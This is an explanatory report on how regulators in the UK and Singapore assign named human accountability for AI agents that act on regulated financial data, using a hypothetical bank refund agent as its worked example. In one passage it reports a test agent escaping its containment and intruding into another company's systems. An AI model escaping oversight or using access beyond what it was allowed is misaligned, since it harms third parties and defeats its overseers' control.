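# Named Accountability for AI Agents That Act on Regulated Data

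## What it means to name someone for an AI agent's actions

Named accountability means that an identified person, and not only an organisation, must answer for what an AI agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as issuing a refund or editing a record, without a person performing each step. Organisations in banking, insurance, health care and other regulated fields now use agents to approve transactions and change records. When clerks did this work, their names were on the file, so someone could ask them about a bad entry. Regulators, auditors and boards have to decide who, if anyone, answers for the work when an agent does it.

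*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that more than half of industry respondents are piloting or deploying agents. Agents barely figured in similar surveys two years earlier. Most of those deployments are still narrow, and people supervise them.

### Agents, regulated data and a refund

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework recommends practices for organisations that deploy agents. Definitions usually include some independent planning, followed by action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. In the agents that offices are now adopting, a language model receives instructions, plans the steps, and calls "tools", software connections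 that let it read a database, write to one or send a payment.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent may do, which depends on the systems it can access and whether it can change their contents or only read them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that follows a detailed written procedure but can move money has a dangerous action-space and little autonomy. By contrast, a research assistant that plans its own work but can only read public web pages has a lot of autonomy and a much less dangerous action-space.

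Mills complains that sellers now call older rules-based workflows "agentic" even when they involve little real autonomy, which he distinguishes from plain automation. When a lender that has scored loan applications by computer for years adds an AI model to the same process, no person's role in it changes. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

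Here, an "autonomous action" is one that an agent takes without a person first approving that particular action, although people have still made choices that shaped it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But OpenAI's staff had told it to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

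Most agents in regulated fields do more routine work on more sensitive data. Regulated data are records, such as payment, accounting, health, medicines-manufacturing and personal data, whose handling is governed by law or a regulator. An agent that can write to such records can put an organisation in breach of its obligations without any of its staff acting that day.

Suppose a bank runs an agent that approves about 2,000 customer refunds a day, each up to £500, and corrects customer records it judges to be wrong. No employee looks at a refund before the money leaves. The agent could pay out up to about £1 million in a day, though each payment is small enough that a bank might once have left it to a junior employee. A customer disputes a £480 charge that they do in fact owe. The agent misreads the account, refunds the money, and amends the record to show that the bank made a mistake. The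 bank has lost £480 and, perhaps more awkwardly, now holds a false record.

### Having to answer, having the task, having to pay, keeping watch

"Who is accountable for that refund?" can mean at least four different things, because people use "accountable" for several different relations to a mistake. The scholarly literature offers little help in choosing among them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, in which the author counted 113 distinct conceptions of the term.

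*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on gaps in AI accountability, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The person who has to explain need not be the person who made the error. In the refund case, the forum might be a regulator or the bank's own board, and the consequences might range from a lost bonus to a ban from the industry.

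Responsibility here means having the task. A manager at the bank can give an engineer the task of writing the agent's instructions and still have to answer for the result. Liability means having to pay or make good the loss. It usually falls on an organisation, so DeBardeleben places liability on the deployer or vendor and accountability on a human being. Oversight means watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. An employee who monitors a screen of refund totals exercises oversight, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that the employee must explain the agent's design to a regulator.

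These can easily be four different parties. The bank bears the £480 loss, an engineer had the job of writing the instructions, a clerk was watching the screen, and an executive who knew nothing about it gets the regulator's letter.

The person named as accountable cannot be the agent itself. Engineers can control an agent by retraining it, restricting its tools or switching it off, but DeBardeleben argues that none of these gives it a stake in what happens next, because it has no career or professional standing to lose. He calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", meaning that the consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system and never on the component that selected the action. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and it doesn't settle which people should be named.

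### Four things a duty can name

Accountability for an AI agent can be assigned at four levels of specificity, and most disagreement over named accountability arises because people have different levels in mind.

The coarsest option is to name the organisation. Four UK regulators took this as their baseline in a 2026 joint discussion paper on agents, which does not set policy. According to *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), a summary by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, the regulators emphasise that the deploying organisation remains legally responsible for compliance however autonomous its agent is. They also describe a "many hands problem", in which the developer of the model, the supplier of the agent system and the business that uses it each hold part of the explanation for an error. Naming the deploying organisation gives outsiders one party to hold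 responsible without having to piece that explanation together. For the wrong refund, that party is the bank, and the regulator need not discover which employee did what.

The next person who could be named is an accountable senior manager, the executive who answers to a regulator or board for the business area in which the agent works. The UK has a developed version of this role in its Senior Managers Regime, which assigns responsibilities in financial firms to named individuals whom regulators can sanction personally. Each senior manager has a formal Statement of Responsibilities. If a breach occurs in that area, the manager's defence depends on having taken "reasonable steps", meaning whatever he or she ought to have done to prevent it. For the £480 refund, the accountable manager would probably be the executive who runs the bank's retail operations. That executive has almost certainly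 never heard of this customer, but must explain whether the bank set sensible limits on the agent, tested it, and would have noticed if it started going wrong.

A narrower duty is to name an agent owner, the person the organisation records as answerable for one particular agent. In the example, this might be the manager of the refunds team, listed beside the agent in an internal register. The owner must answer more specific questions than the executive, such as why this agent could pay up to £500 and not £200, or why it could amend the record in the same step as the payment. IMDA comes close to recommending such an owner. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and says they may need to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. An organisation could therefore follow this advice by naming only a department, without recording any individual.

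The narrowest duty names an action approver, the person who authorises a single agent action before it takes effect. Engineers and regulators call this design "human in the loop". IMDA suggests it for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. Under the bank's present design, the wrong refund has no action approver, and the bank would have to rebuild the process to create one. At a minute per refund, 2,000 approvals a day would take more than 33 hours, which is full-time work for at least four people. The bank could instead require approval only for refunds above, say, £400, which would have covered this refund but left smaller ones without a named approver.

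The bank stays liable for an agent's actions even if it can also name an executive, an owner and an approver. But each step down from the bank to the approver requires more evidence. To hold the bank to account, a regulator needs to know only that the agent was the bank's. To hold an approver to account, it needs an audit trail, which is a protected record of who or what took an action, when, and under whose authority. It also needs some reason to think that the approver could have known better. Some people say that every agent must have a named human, and others reply that this is impossible at scale. Quite often the first group means an executive and the second means an approver, and they would agree if they noticed the difference.

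### The autonomy spectrum

Whether an approver exists at all depends on how an organisation has divided the work between person and machine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles that a user can take, and they treat the choice among them as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still sit on a short leash. Mills adapts their scheme into an "autonomy spectrum" for financial services. In every case the label describes the human:

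- **Operator:** the person does the work and uses the AI as a tool, for example to summarise a customer's complaint.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together, for example by working through the customer's account history.
- **Consultant:** the AI leads and recommends a course, and the person gives guidance and decides.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares an action, and the person authorises it at the key steps.
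- **Observer:** the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the person monitors the results.

"Consultant" is the label most likely to mislead, because it sounds like it describes the AI but refers to the person the AI consults.

The refund agent works with a human observer, the arrangement that Mills expects to put the most strain on the Senior Managers Regime. The bank need not treat all of the agent's actions alike. It could let refunds go through under observation but require an approver for any change to a customer's record, because a false record can keep causing trouble after the money has been recovered. Mills does not predict that every use of AI will move along the whole spectrum, and he expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks further than weighty ones.

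### What "require" means

Whether a named person "will be required" depends on who sets the requirement, because regulators, auditors and boards have different powers.

A regulator can make rules or issue guidance. In the UK, the FCA's board makes rules by legal instrument, using powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as the FCA's *Reader's Guide* to its rulebook explains. A firm that breaks a rule can face sanctions for the breach itself. Guidance is weaker. In an older text of its enforcement guide, the FCA states that guidance is not binding and that it illustrates some ways to comply with the rules, but not the only ones.

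Guidance that a regulator supervises against falls between the two, and it is harder to say what such guidance requires. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks with "clear accountabilities". Institutions should meet part of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, and MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. MAS guidelines do not have the force of statute. *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a reference page by the law firm Baker McKenzie, states that contravening them is not a criminal offence and brings no civil penalty. But how well an institution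 observes them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, and MAS may require additional measures if it is dissatisfied, so a bank in that position may have little practical room to treat the guidelines as optional.

An auditor can refuse to rely on an internal control, which is a procedure that prevents or detects errors and fraud in an organisation's records and reports. Suppose the bank tells its auditor that the refunds manager reviews the agent's payments every week, but the manager cannot produce evidence of this. The auditor may disregard the reviews and test the refunds some other way, at greater cost to the bank, or report that the evidence is inadequate. Auditors do not make rules, but they can take either step without a law about AI.

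A board can forbid a deployment or permit it on conditions, such as requiring every agent to have a named owner before it goes live. IMDA counts board members among the leaders who define what an organisation may use agents for and which data those agents may access. Such limits naturally belong in the delegation of authority, the organisation's written record of who may make which commitments on its behalf, and up to what limit. The £500 ceiling should be recorded there, next to the ceilings for human staff. A board's decision can take effect the same day, but it binds only that organisation.

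Software vendors also often say what regulators "will require". Unless a vendor can cite a rule or a published supervisory expectation, that is a forecast from a company with a commercial interest in it.

### The main views

No firm that responded to Mills asked him to change the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime. One view is that the existing rules suffice because a named executive already answers for the business area, whatever tools it uses. Others want regulators to spell out duties for agents, and Stephenson Harwood's *Agentic finance, the FCA and a brave new world* argues that the framework will need "a more radical adaptation" than clearer guidance. A rival position, which DeBardeleben finds partly right, is that the organisation alone should answer, as the firms behind autopilots and medical devices already do. Some also object to naming an individual who could not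 have controlled the agent, because that person would be a scapegoat.

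## The view that existing senior manager rules are enough

The FCA holds that the UK already has named accountability for AI agents, because it has it for almost everything a financial firm does. The executive responsible for a bank's retail operations is responsible for its refunds, whether a clerk or an agent issued them. David Geale, responsible for payments and digital finance at the FCA, said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. Aveni (2026), a company that sells AI software to financial firms, quotes the phrase from a House of Commons report and adds that the same accountability rules apply to a spreadsheet or a junior adviser.

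Most firms appear to think the existing senior manager rules are enough. Whether they are right depends on how the Senior Managers Regime works, especially what a regulator must prove before it can punish anyone.

### How a name becomes attached to a business area

The regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other firms that the FCA authorises since 2019. It starts from a list of jobs called senior management functions, including chief executive, chief finance officer, chief risk officer and head of compliance. The FCA designates some of these functions, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, designates others. Except as temporary cover, nobody may perform one without a regulator's approval.

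No function on the list is specific to AI. In a large bank, the chief operations officer would normally be responsible for the technology behind the refund agent, the chief risk officer for the framework used to manage its risks, and the executive who runs retail banking for the refunds.

The firm submits the person's Statement of Responsibilities with the application for approval, and must update it when the areas it covers change significantly. Banks and other large firms also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that every part of the business has an executive responsible for it. A supervisor can therefore identify the responsible executive before anything goes wrong. Agents change little in this part of the regime, because the statement describes an area of business rather than the tools used in it. A bank that replaces twelve clerks with an agent need not rewrite the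 statement unless the change also moves the work to another executive's department.

Senior managers must also obey personal conduct rules, which require them to take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and compliant with regulation. If they delegate, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and to oversee what that person does. The delegation rule is awkward to apply to agents, because an agent is not a person. On the natural reading, the retail executive delegates refunds to the refunds manager, who uses an agent, and the executive must make sure the manager is competent to run one. A manager who was excellent at supervising clerks may not be competent to run an agent.

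### What the regulator has to prove

The sharpest part of the regime is the statutory "duty of responsibility" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To sanction an executive under it, the FCA or the PRA must show that:

- the person was a senior manager at the relevant time;
- the firm breached a regulatory requirement;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
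- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

The regulator must prove all of this. A 2013 Act would have presumed a bank's senior manager responsible for a breach unless the manager could prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that presumption in 2016, before it took effect. People in the industry still call reasonable steps a defence. In practice, an executive under investigation does need to produce records of what they did, but the executive wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

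The Act does not list the steps. Under its own guidance, the FCA compares the executive with a competent senior manager in the same position, with the same responsibilities, at the time of the events. It considers the size and complexity of the business, what the executive knew or ought to have known, whether they tried to understand the activity, and how well they oversaw anyone they delegated the work to.

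Suppose the bank's refund agent wrongly amends a customer's record in 1% of cases. At 2,000 refunds a day, that is 20 false records daily, or about 3,600 in the six months before the FCA finds out. The FCA could probably show easily that the bank had breached its obligations and that the retail executive was responsible for refunds. The dispute would be about whether she had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. If she had arranged for staff to check 50 randomly chosen refunds a week, they would have had about an 87% chance of seeing at least one false record within four weeks, provided they could recognise it. She would have a good answer for the FCA if she had set up such checks and acted on the results, even if she had never looked at a refund herself. It would be hard to justify having no checks, because they take only a few hours of someone's time.

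The same checks work much less well against rare errors. If the agent makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 refunds, it makes one every five days, but staff who check 50 refunds a week would take nearly four years on average to find one. It is much harder to say what a competent executive would have done to prevent such mistakes. Perhaps she should have barred the agent from any action in which a rare mistake does serious damage. The reasonable steps test is therefore workable for agents whose errors are common enough to find with a modest amount of checking, but it becomes vaguer as errors get rarer.

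### A second name for model risk, and an Australian relative

Banks may need to name another senior manager for the refund agent, because the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, in effect since May 2024, expects certain banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for their framework for managing that risk. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The statement is a supervisory expectation, not a rule. It covers banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital, so many smaller firms fall outside it.

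This executive is accountable for whether the bank keeps a list of its models, validates them before use and monitors their performance. The retail executive is still accountable for the refunds. If the agent was never tested on disputed charges, the FCA or the PRA could reasonably question both executives.

Mills expects these frameworks to be harder to apply to agents. Banks built them around validating a model when it is deployed, but newer AI models may update continuously, depend on inputs from outside suppliers and give different answers to similar questions, so a validation may be out of date within months. He thinks firms will have to add live monitoring for "drift", a decline in performance as customers, products or the model itself change.

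Australia's Financial Accountability Regime resembles the UK's senior manager rules. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025, and the country's prudential and conduct regulators run it jointly. Firms register "accountable persons", who must take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of specified financial laws. Regulators can disqualify those who fail, and firms must reduce their deferred bonuses. The Australian statute lists some of these steps, including proper risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. The UK leaves that detail to guidance. Neither regime needs amending to cover AI agents, because both hold people responsible for an area of the business, whatever technology it uses.

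### The case for leaving the rules alone

The best argument for the existing regime is that senior managers have always answered for work they did not see. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in the PA Consulting article *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. An executive with 500 refund clerks relied on spending limits, training, spot checks and a route for reporting problems. Each of these has a counterpart for an agent, and some may be better. For example, a clerk can forget a £500 refund limit, but an agent cannot exceed it if engineers have built it into the payment system rather than only writing it into the agent's instructions.

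The comparison is imperfect because five hundred clerks make different mistakes, and one of them may notice a colleague doing something odd, while one agent can repeat the same mistake in every similar case until someone stops it. This is a reason to expect more monitoring from the executive, and the reasonable steps test already allows for that because it takes the nature of the business into account. The FCA doesn't need a new rule to argue that a competent manager would have watched an agent more closely than a team of clerks.

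Under the regime, firms also cannot transfer accountability to their AI suppliers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or obtained it from a supplier. In a 2026 survey of UK financial firms, third-party implementations made up 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. If responsibility moved to the supplier along with the software, a bank could avoid it for its most important systems by signing a contract.

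Mills also argues that a firm racing to adopt AI might pursue growth above all else and treat regulatory fines as one more expense. He thinks personal accountability could restrain this, presumably because an executive cannot pass the loss of a career on to the bank. How strongly the threat affects conduct is an empirical question, separate from the legal argument.

The FCA's main reason for not writing extra rules for AI is the pace of change. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance guide, the FCA's chief executive Nikhil Rathi confirmed in December 2025 that the regulator planned no AI-specific rules, because the technology evolves "every three to six months". Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told the Commons Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to introduce "prescriptive AI rules". The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *AI regulation in financial services*,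 reads this as a deliberate choice to support innovation while leaving room to tighten expectations later through guidance.

The pace of AI development is a good reason for the FCA to refuse to prescribe technical methods, but a weaker reason for it to stay silent about what an accountable executive should do. If the FCA had specified in 2023 how firms must test a chatbot, the specification would be of little use for an agent that edits records. A rule requiring firms to record which executive approved an agent's spending limit would not go out of date when a new model appears.

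### What the Mills Review concluded

The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, is the fullest examination of this view so far. It drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with firms, technology companies, academics and consumer groups. Firms unanimously wanted the accountability model left unchanged, but they also wanted clarity about how to comply with it as they automate.

That unanimity is decent evidence that firms can tolerate the regime, but weaker evidence that it protects customers, which firms are not best placed to judge. Firms had an obvious reason not to invite stricter rules, and a familiar regime is attractive to those who have already paid for legal advice on it. But they had just as good a reason to ask for lighter personal liability, and none did.

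Mills largely agreed with the firms. None of his seven priority recommendations would create a senior management function for AI. There is a sensible case against creating one, although he does not make it at length. If a bank had a chief AI executive, the head of retail banking might start to see a wrong refund as that person's problem. But Mills's support for the firms' view varied with how autonomous the AI was.

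| Human role | How well the Senior Managers Regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|
| Operator | Effectively, because a person directly oversees each task |
| Collaborator | Effectively, because accountability stays clear when people and AI share the work |
| Consultant | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | Accountability stays clear, but overseeing the process becomes harder |
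| Observer | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control |

Mills warns elsewhere in the review that a gap could open in both the approver and observer roles. Regulators might not be able to identify who was actually responsible for an outcome, and the person responsible on paper might not have meaningful control. He attributes the risk to the opacity of more autonomous systems and to factors such as drift.

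Every senior manager has a written statement of what he or she answers for, so the FCA knows whom to investigate, however opaque the agent is. But to sanction that person, the FCA must also establish what a competent executive would have done. That could be very hard if a supplier had changed the underlying model in March and nobody could reconstruct why the agent began to misread accounts in April. Because the burden of proof is on the FCA, the executive benefits when the agent's behaviour can't be explained.

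Executives tend to worry about the reverse, that they will be blamed for something they could not have controlled. The legal test gives them some protection against a formal sanction, but much less against a long investigation or a board that wants to cut their bonuses. The gap could therefore leave the regulator unable to prove a case and the executive unable to resolve the matter.

Mills forecasts two developments that might reduce the problem. Future models may be less opaque than current ones, and better assurance tools, which test a system before deployment and keep checking it afterwards, may make it easier for executives to take reasonable steps. In the meantime, he recommends that the FCA track how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and use what supervisors find to decide whether the framework needs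 more substantial changes. He believes the FCA can do this within the existing framework. His recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's board and executives will decide whether to follow them.

The law firm Slaughter and May accepts in its post *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) that the existing principles are enough for now, but asks how they would work once no person reviews what an agent does.

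### How many firms are at the difficult end

If hardly any firms use agents in this way, the FCA has time to work out its answer. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, which reports on a joint survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed broadly autonomous ones, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% were using agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year, so the refund agent is unusual by that measure.

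The 2% figure is probably too reassuring. About 46% of the firms had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and the refund agent, with its £500 limit, arguably fits that description. If no person approves each action, the human is already close to being an observer, even when the agent has little freedom in how it works. The survey's categories describe the AI's autonomy, while Mills's describe the human's role, so they do not match exactly. Some of the 46% may therefore already have agents in the roles where he expects the regime to come under strain. These percentages describe only the firms that took part in the survey, not the whole sector.

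Nearly all of the larger firms could presumably name someone if the FCA asked. GLACIS reports that in the 2024 edition of the same survey, 84% of firms had an individual accountable for their approach to AI. Neither GLACIS nor DIGIT gives a later figure on named people, and this one predates the spread of agents. DIGIT reports that in October 2026, 94% of the firms in the detailed survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

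These numbers suggest that appointing someone is the easier part. A person who answers for a firm's "approach to AI" may not know that the refund agent exists. An executive whose firm does not monitor its agents would have trouble persuading the FCA that she had taken reasonable steps, regardless of the firm's written policy.

### What the regulator has published since

Pressure for more detail began before Mills reported. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the committee thought the regulators were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to explain in practical detail, before the year was out, how the consumer protection rules already in force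 apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers should have when AI may cause harm. The FCA is not obliged to follow the committee's recommendations.

The MPs complained that executives had a duty without an adequate description of it, but they did not ask for a new regime. Aveni puts the complaint more strongly, writing that firms' risk and compliance chiefs are accountable for something the regulator "has not finished explaining". Aveni sells products to compliance departments and so benefits from their worry, but the committee's request supports it on this point.

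The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's schemes for testing AI with firms. It adds no rules. Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found governance was lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

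The finding that accountability is unclear challenges the view that existing rules are enough. Defenders of that view can reply that the rules are clear and firms have failed to follow them. But the regime is meant to settle who answers for what, so if many firms are unclear about who answers for AI, the rules may also be at fault. The finding fits either explanation, and choosing between them would require evidence about what those firms had tried to do.

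On 24 November the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) presents the document as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. In Albu's more detailed account, firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

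On that basis, the retail executive should know that the refund agent can issue refunds of up to £500 without approval, that it can also alter records, and that someone can stop it during a sudden surge of refunds. Less than a week later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Setting such limits is among the easier steps for an executive to document.

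The November page also covers customers' own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept payments on the agent's instructions. The executive may therefore have to answer for how her bank responds to agents it neither built nor bought. The FCA intends to update the page regularly and to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, so these expectations are likely to grow.

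### The complaint that executives still don't know what is expected

David Rundle, a partner at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (18 November 2026) that the October paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations" and that AI exposes a gap in senior management's accountability.

A lawyer who advises executives would understandably find a collection of examples frustrating. The retail executive wants to know whether checking 50 refunds a week is enough. She can learn what would please the FCA from an example of a firm with excellent monitoring, and what would not from an example of a firm with none, but her own bank is almost certainly somewhere in between. The duty of responsibility depends on the minimum that a competent manager would have done, and she can't work out that minimum from either example.

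The FCA can fairly reply that nobody can fix the minimum in advance. Fifty checks a week might be ample for small refunds that the bank can easily reverse, but far too few for changes to medical details on an insurance file. The test can cover both cases because it sets no number. If the FCA published one, firms would adopt it whether or not it suited their agents, and executives would cite it when something went wrong. This is a good argument against a single standard, but a weaker one against worked cases, in which the FCA would describe an agent, a failure and the precautions an executive took, and say whether it would have considered them reasonable.

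Executives may get such cases from enforcement instead. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning that the FCA is preparing to act, through supervision and enforcement, on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. This is the lawyers' prediction, not an FCA announcement. If they are right, the October paper may matter more than its critics think. The FCA has to prove what a competent manager would have known and done. For any failure after 19 October 2026, it can point to the paper's published account of weak oversight and ask why the executive did not act on it. It could do so even if the executive had found the paper too vague to follow.

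The November page, published after Rundle wrote, covers agents in more detail. But understanding an agent's autonomy, risks and controls is still about what an executive should know, whereas the Treasury Committee asked how much assurance she must obtain. The committee's deadline is the end of December.

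## The view that regulators should spell out who answers for agents

The bank executive who can't tell whether 50 checks a week is enough illustrates the case for more explicit rules. Under a general duty, she learns what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, from an investigator who has had months to consider it. Until then, her bank and every other bank have to guess. One bank may name an owner for each agent and pay staff to review its decisions, while a competitor decides that its retail executive's Statement of Responsibilities already covers the matter and spends nothing. If neither bank's agents fail, the careful bank has higher costs and no visible benefit.

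The guessing matters more for agents than for clerks, because more organisations affect what an agent does. Suppose the developer of the model behind the refund agent updates it in March, and the vendor that built the agent adjusts its instructions to suit. The refunds team has recently raised the agent's limit from £200 to £500 because customers were complaining about delays. In April a clerk notices two odd refunds and mentions them in a chat channel that nobody monitors. By May the agent has written hundreds of false records. Everyone acted defensibly, but nobody had the job of retesting the agent after the model changed.

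The UK's general duty would still apply to the executive. She could have assigned the retest herself, and defenders of the existing rules would say a competent executive would have done so. But in its October 2026 paper, the FCA found unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring at firms that had been subject to the Senior Managers Regime for years. A regulator has some reason to divide up the work itself if firms don't do so when the law leaves it to them.

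Explicit duties would also be easier to enforce than the reasonable steps test. The FCA could quickly check whether the bank had recorded an owner for the agent and whether that owner had the power to switch it off.

Financial firms already spell out such limits for people. A fund manager's mandate specifies what she may buy and how much. Ravi Menon, former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked in November 2026 why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries" than an experienced portfolio manager. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports his view that banks and wealth managers must curb agents' autonomy over clients' money. Menon was talking about limits on the agent, but a mandate also carries the name of the person who signed it.

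### What MAS asks of boards and senior managers

Singapore has put more of this in writing than the UK has. The MAS guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan reports, so they would cover the refund agent without any special provision for agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks from development to use, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

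The first expectation is that the board and senior management set the institution's risk appetite (how much risk it is prepared to accept) and the frameworks, policies and procedures for staying within it. For the refund agent, a board might decide to tolerate a few wrong payments a day but almost no false records. The refunds team would then know which of the agent's two powers to worry about.

None of the four expectations is that each AI use should have a named owner. "Clear accountabilities" could mean a person for every agent or an executive for every department, and an institution that chose the second could reasonably argue that it had done what MAS asked. MAS's November 2025 consultation draft came a little closer. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the draft called for an accurate and comprehensive inventory of all AI use cases within the firm. An inventory is a natural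 place to record owners, since whoever maintains it will want to know whom to contact about each entry, but a firm could list its systems without naming anyone responsible for them.

Singapore has separate guidelines for naming executives, MAS's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since September 2021. Under these, institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and hold them responsible for the business they run. The retail executive's counterpart in Singapore would therefore already answer for refunds. The AI guidelines give more detail on what she should have in place, but they do not add an accountable person below her.

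MAS and the FCA take the same position on suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If the vendor's new instructions caused the false records, the bank would still answer to MAS for them, though it could sue the vendor afterwards if its contract allowed.

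The guidelines take effect in two phases. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase starts on 7 October 2027 and covers oversight and risk management systems. The second, due by 7 October 2028, covers controls over the AI life cycle and the institution's capability to manage AI. The order is sensible because somebody has to be in charge before anyone can build the controls. But for up to a year, an executive could be clearly accountable for an agent whose testing and monitoring need not yet meet the guidelines.

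Both parts remain supervisory expectations, without the force of law. MAS could have issued a notice, which binds the institutions it is addressed to, but chose not to. It has left open whether agents need owners of their own, and plans to consult on agents in 2027. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that MAS is also developing a common protocol for banks to verify the agents that customers send to them.

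### How the Singapore framework for agents divides the work

The most detailed official attempt to say who does what is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which comes from outside financial regulation and supplied several of the definitions used earlier. IMDA, a Singapore agency, wrote it for organisations in any sector, and following it is voluntary. One of its four parts is about making people "meaningfully accountable". IMDA says this is needed because accountability becomes diffuse, the same reason that supporters of explicit duties give.

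IMDA first divides the supply chain into model developers, tool and platform providers, companies that build agents from their products, the organisation that deploys the agent, and end users. Because the deployer remains accountable, it should use its contracts to set out each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection, and should ask suppliers for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. A bank that followed this advice would probably have had a clause requiring the vendor to warn it about the March update.

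Inside the deploying organisation, IMDA illustrates how four groups might share the work:

- **Key decision makers**, such as board members and department heads, set the goals for agents, decide what they may be used for, limit the data they can reach, and establish how problems are escalated.
- **Product teams** design the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it.
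- **Cybersecurity teams** set baseline protections and regularly try to break the agent's defences.
- **Users** follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

This list makes it much easier to say what went wrong with the refunds, because it separates one vague failure into two specific ones. The product team was responsible for monitoring the agent after launch and should have noticed that its behaviour had changed. The clerk was responsible for reporting the odd refunds, and he more or less did, but the decision makers had not given him a working way to do so.

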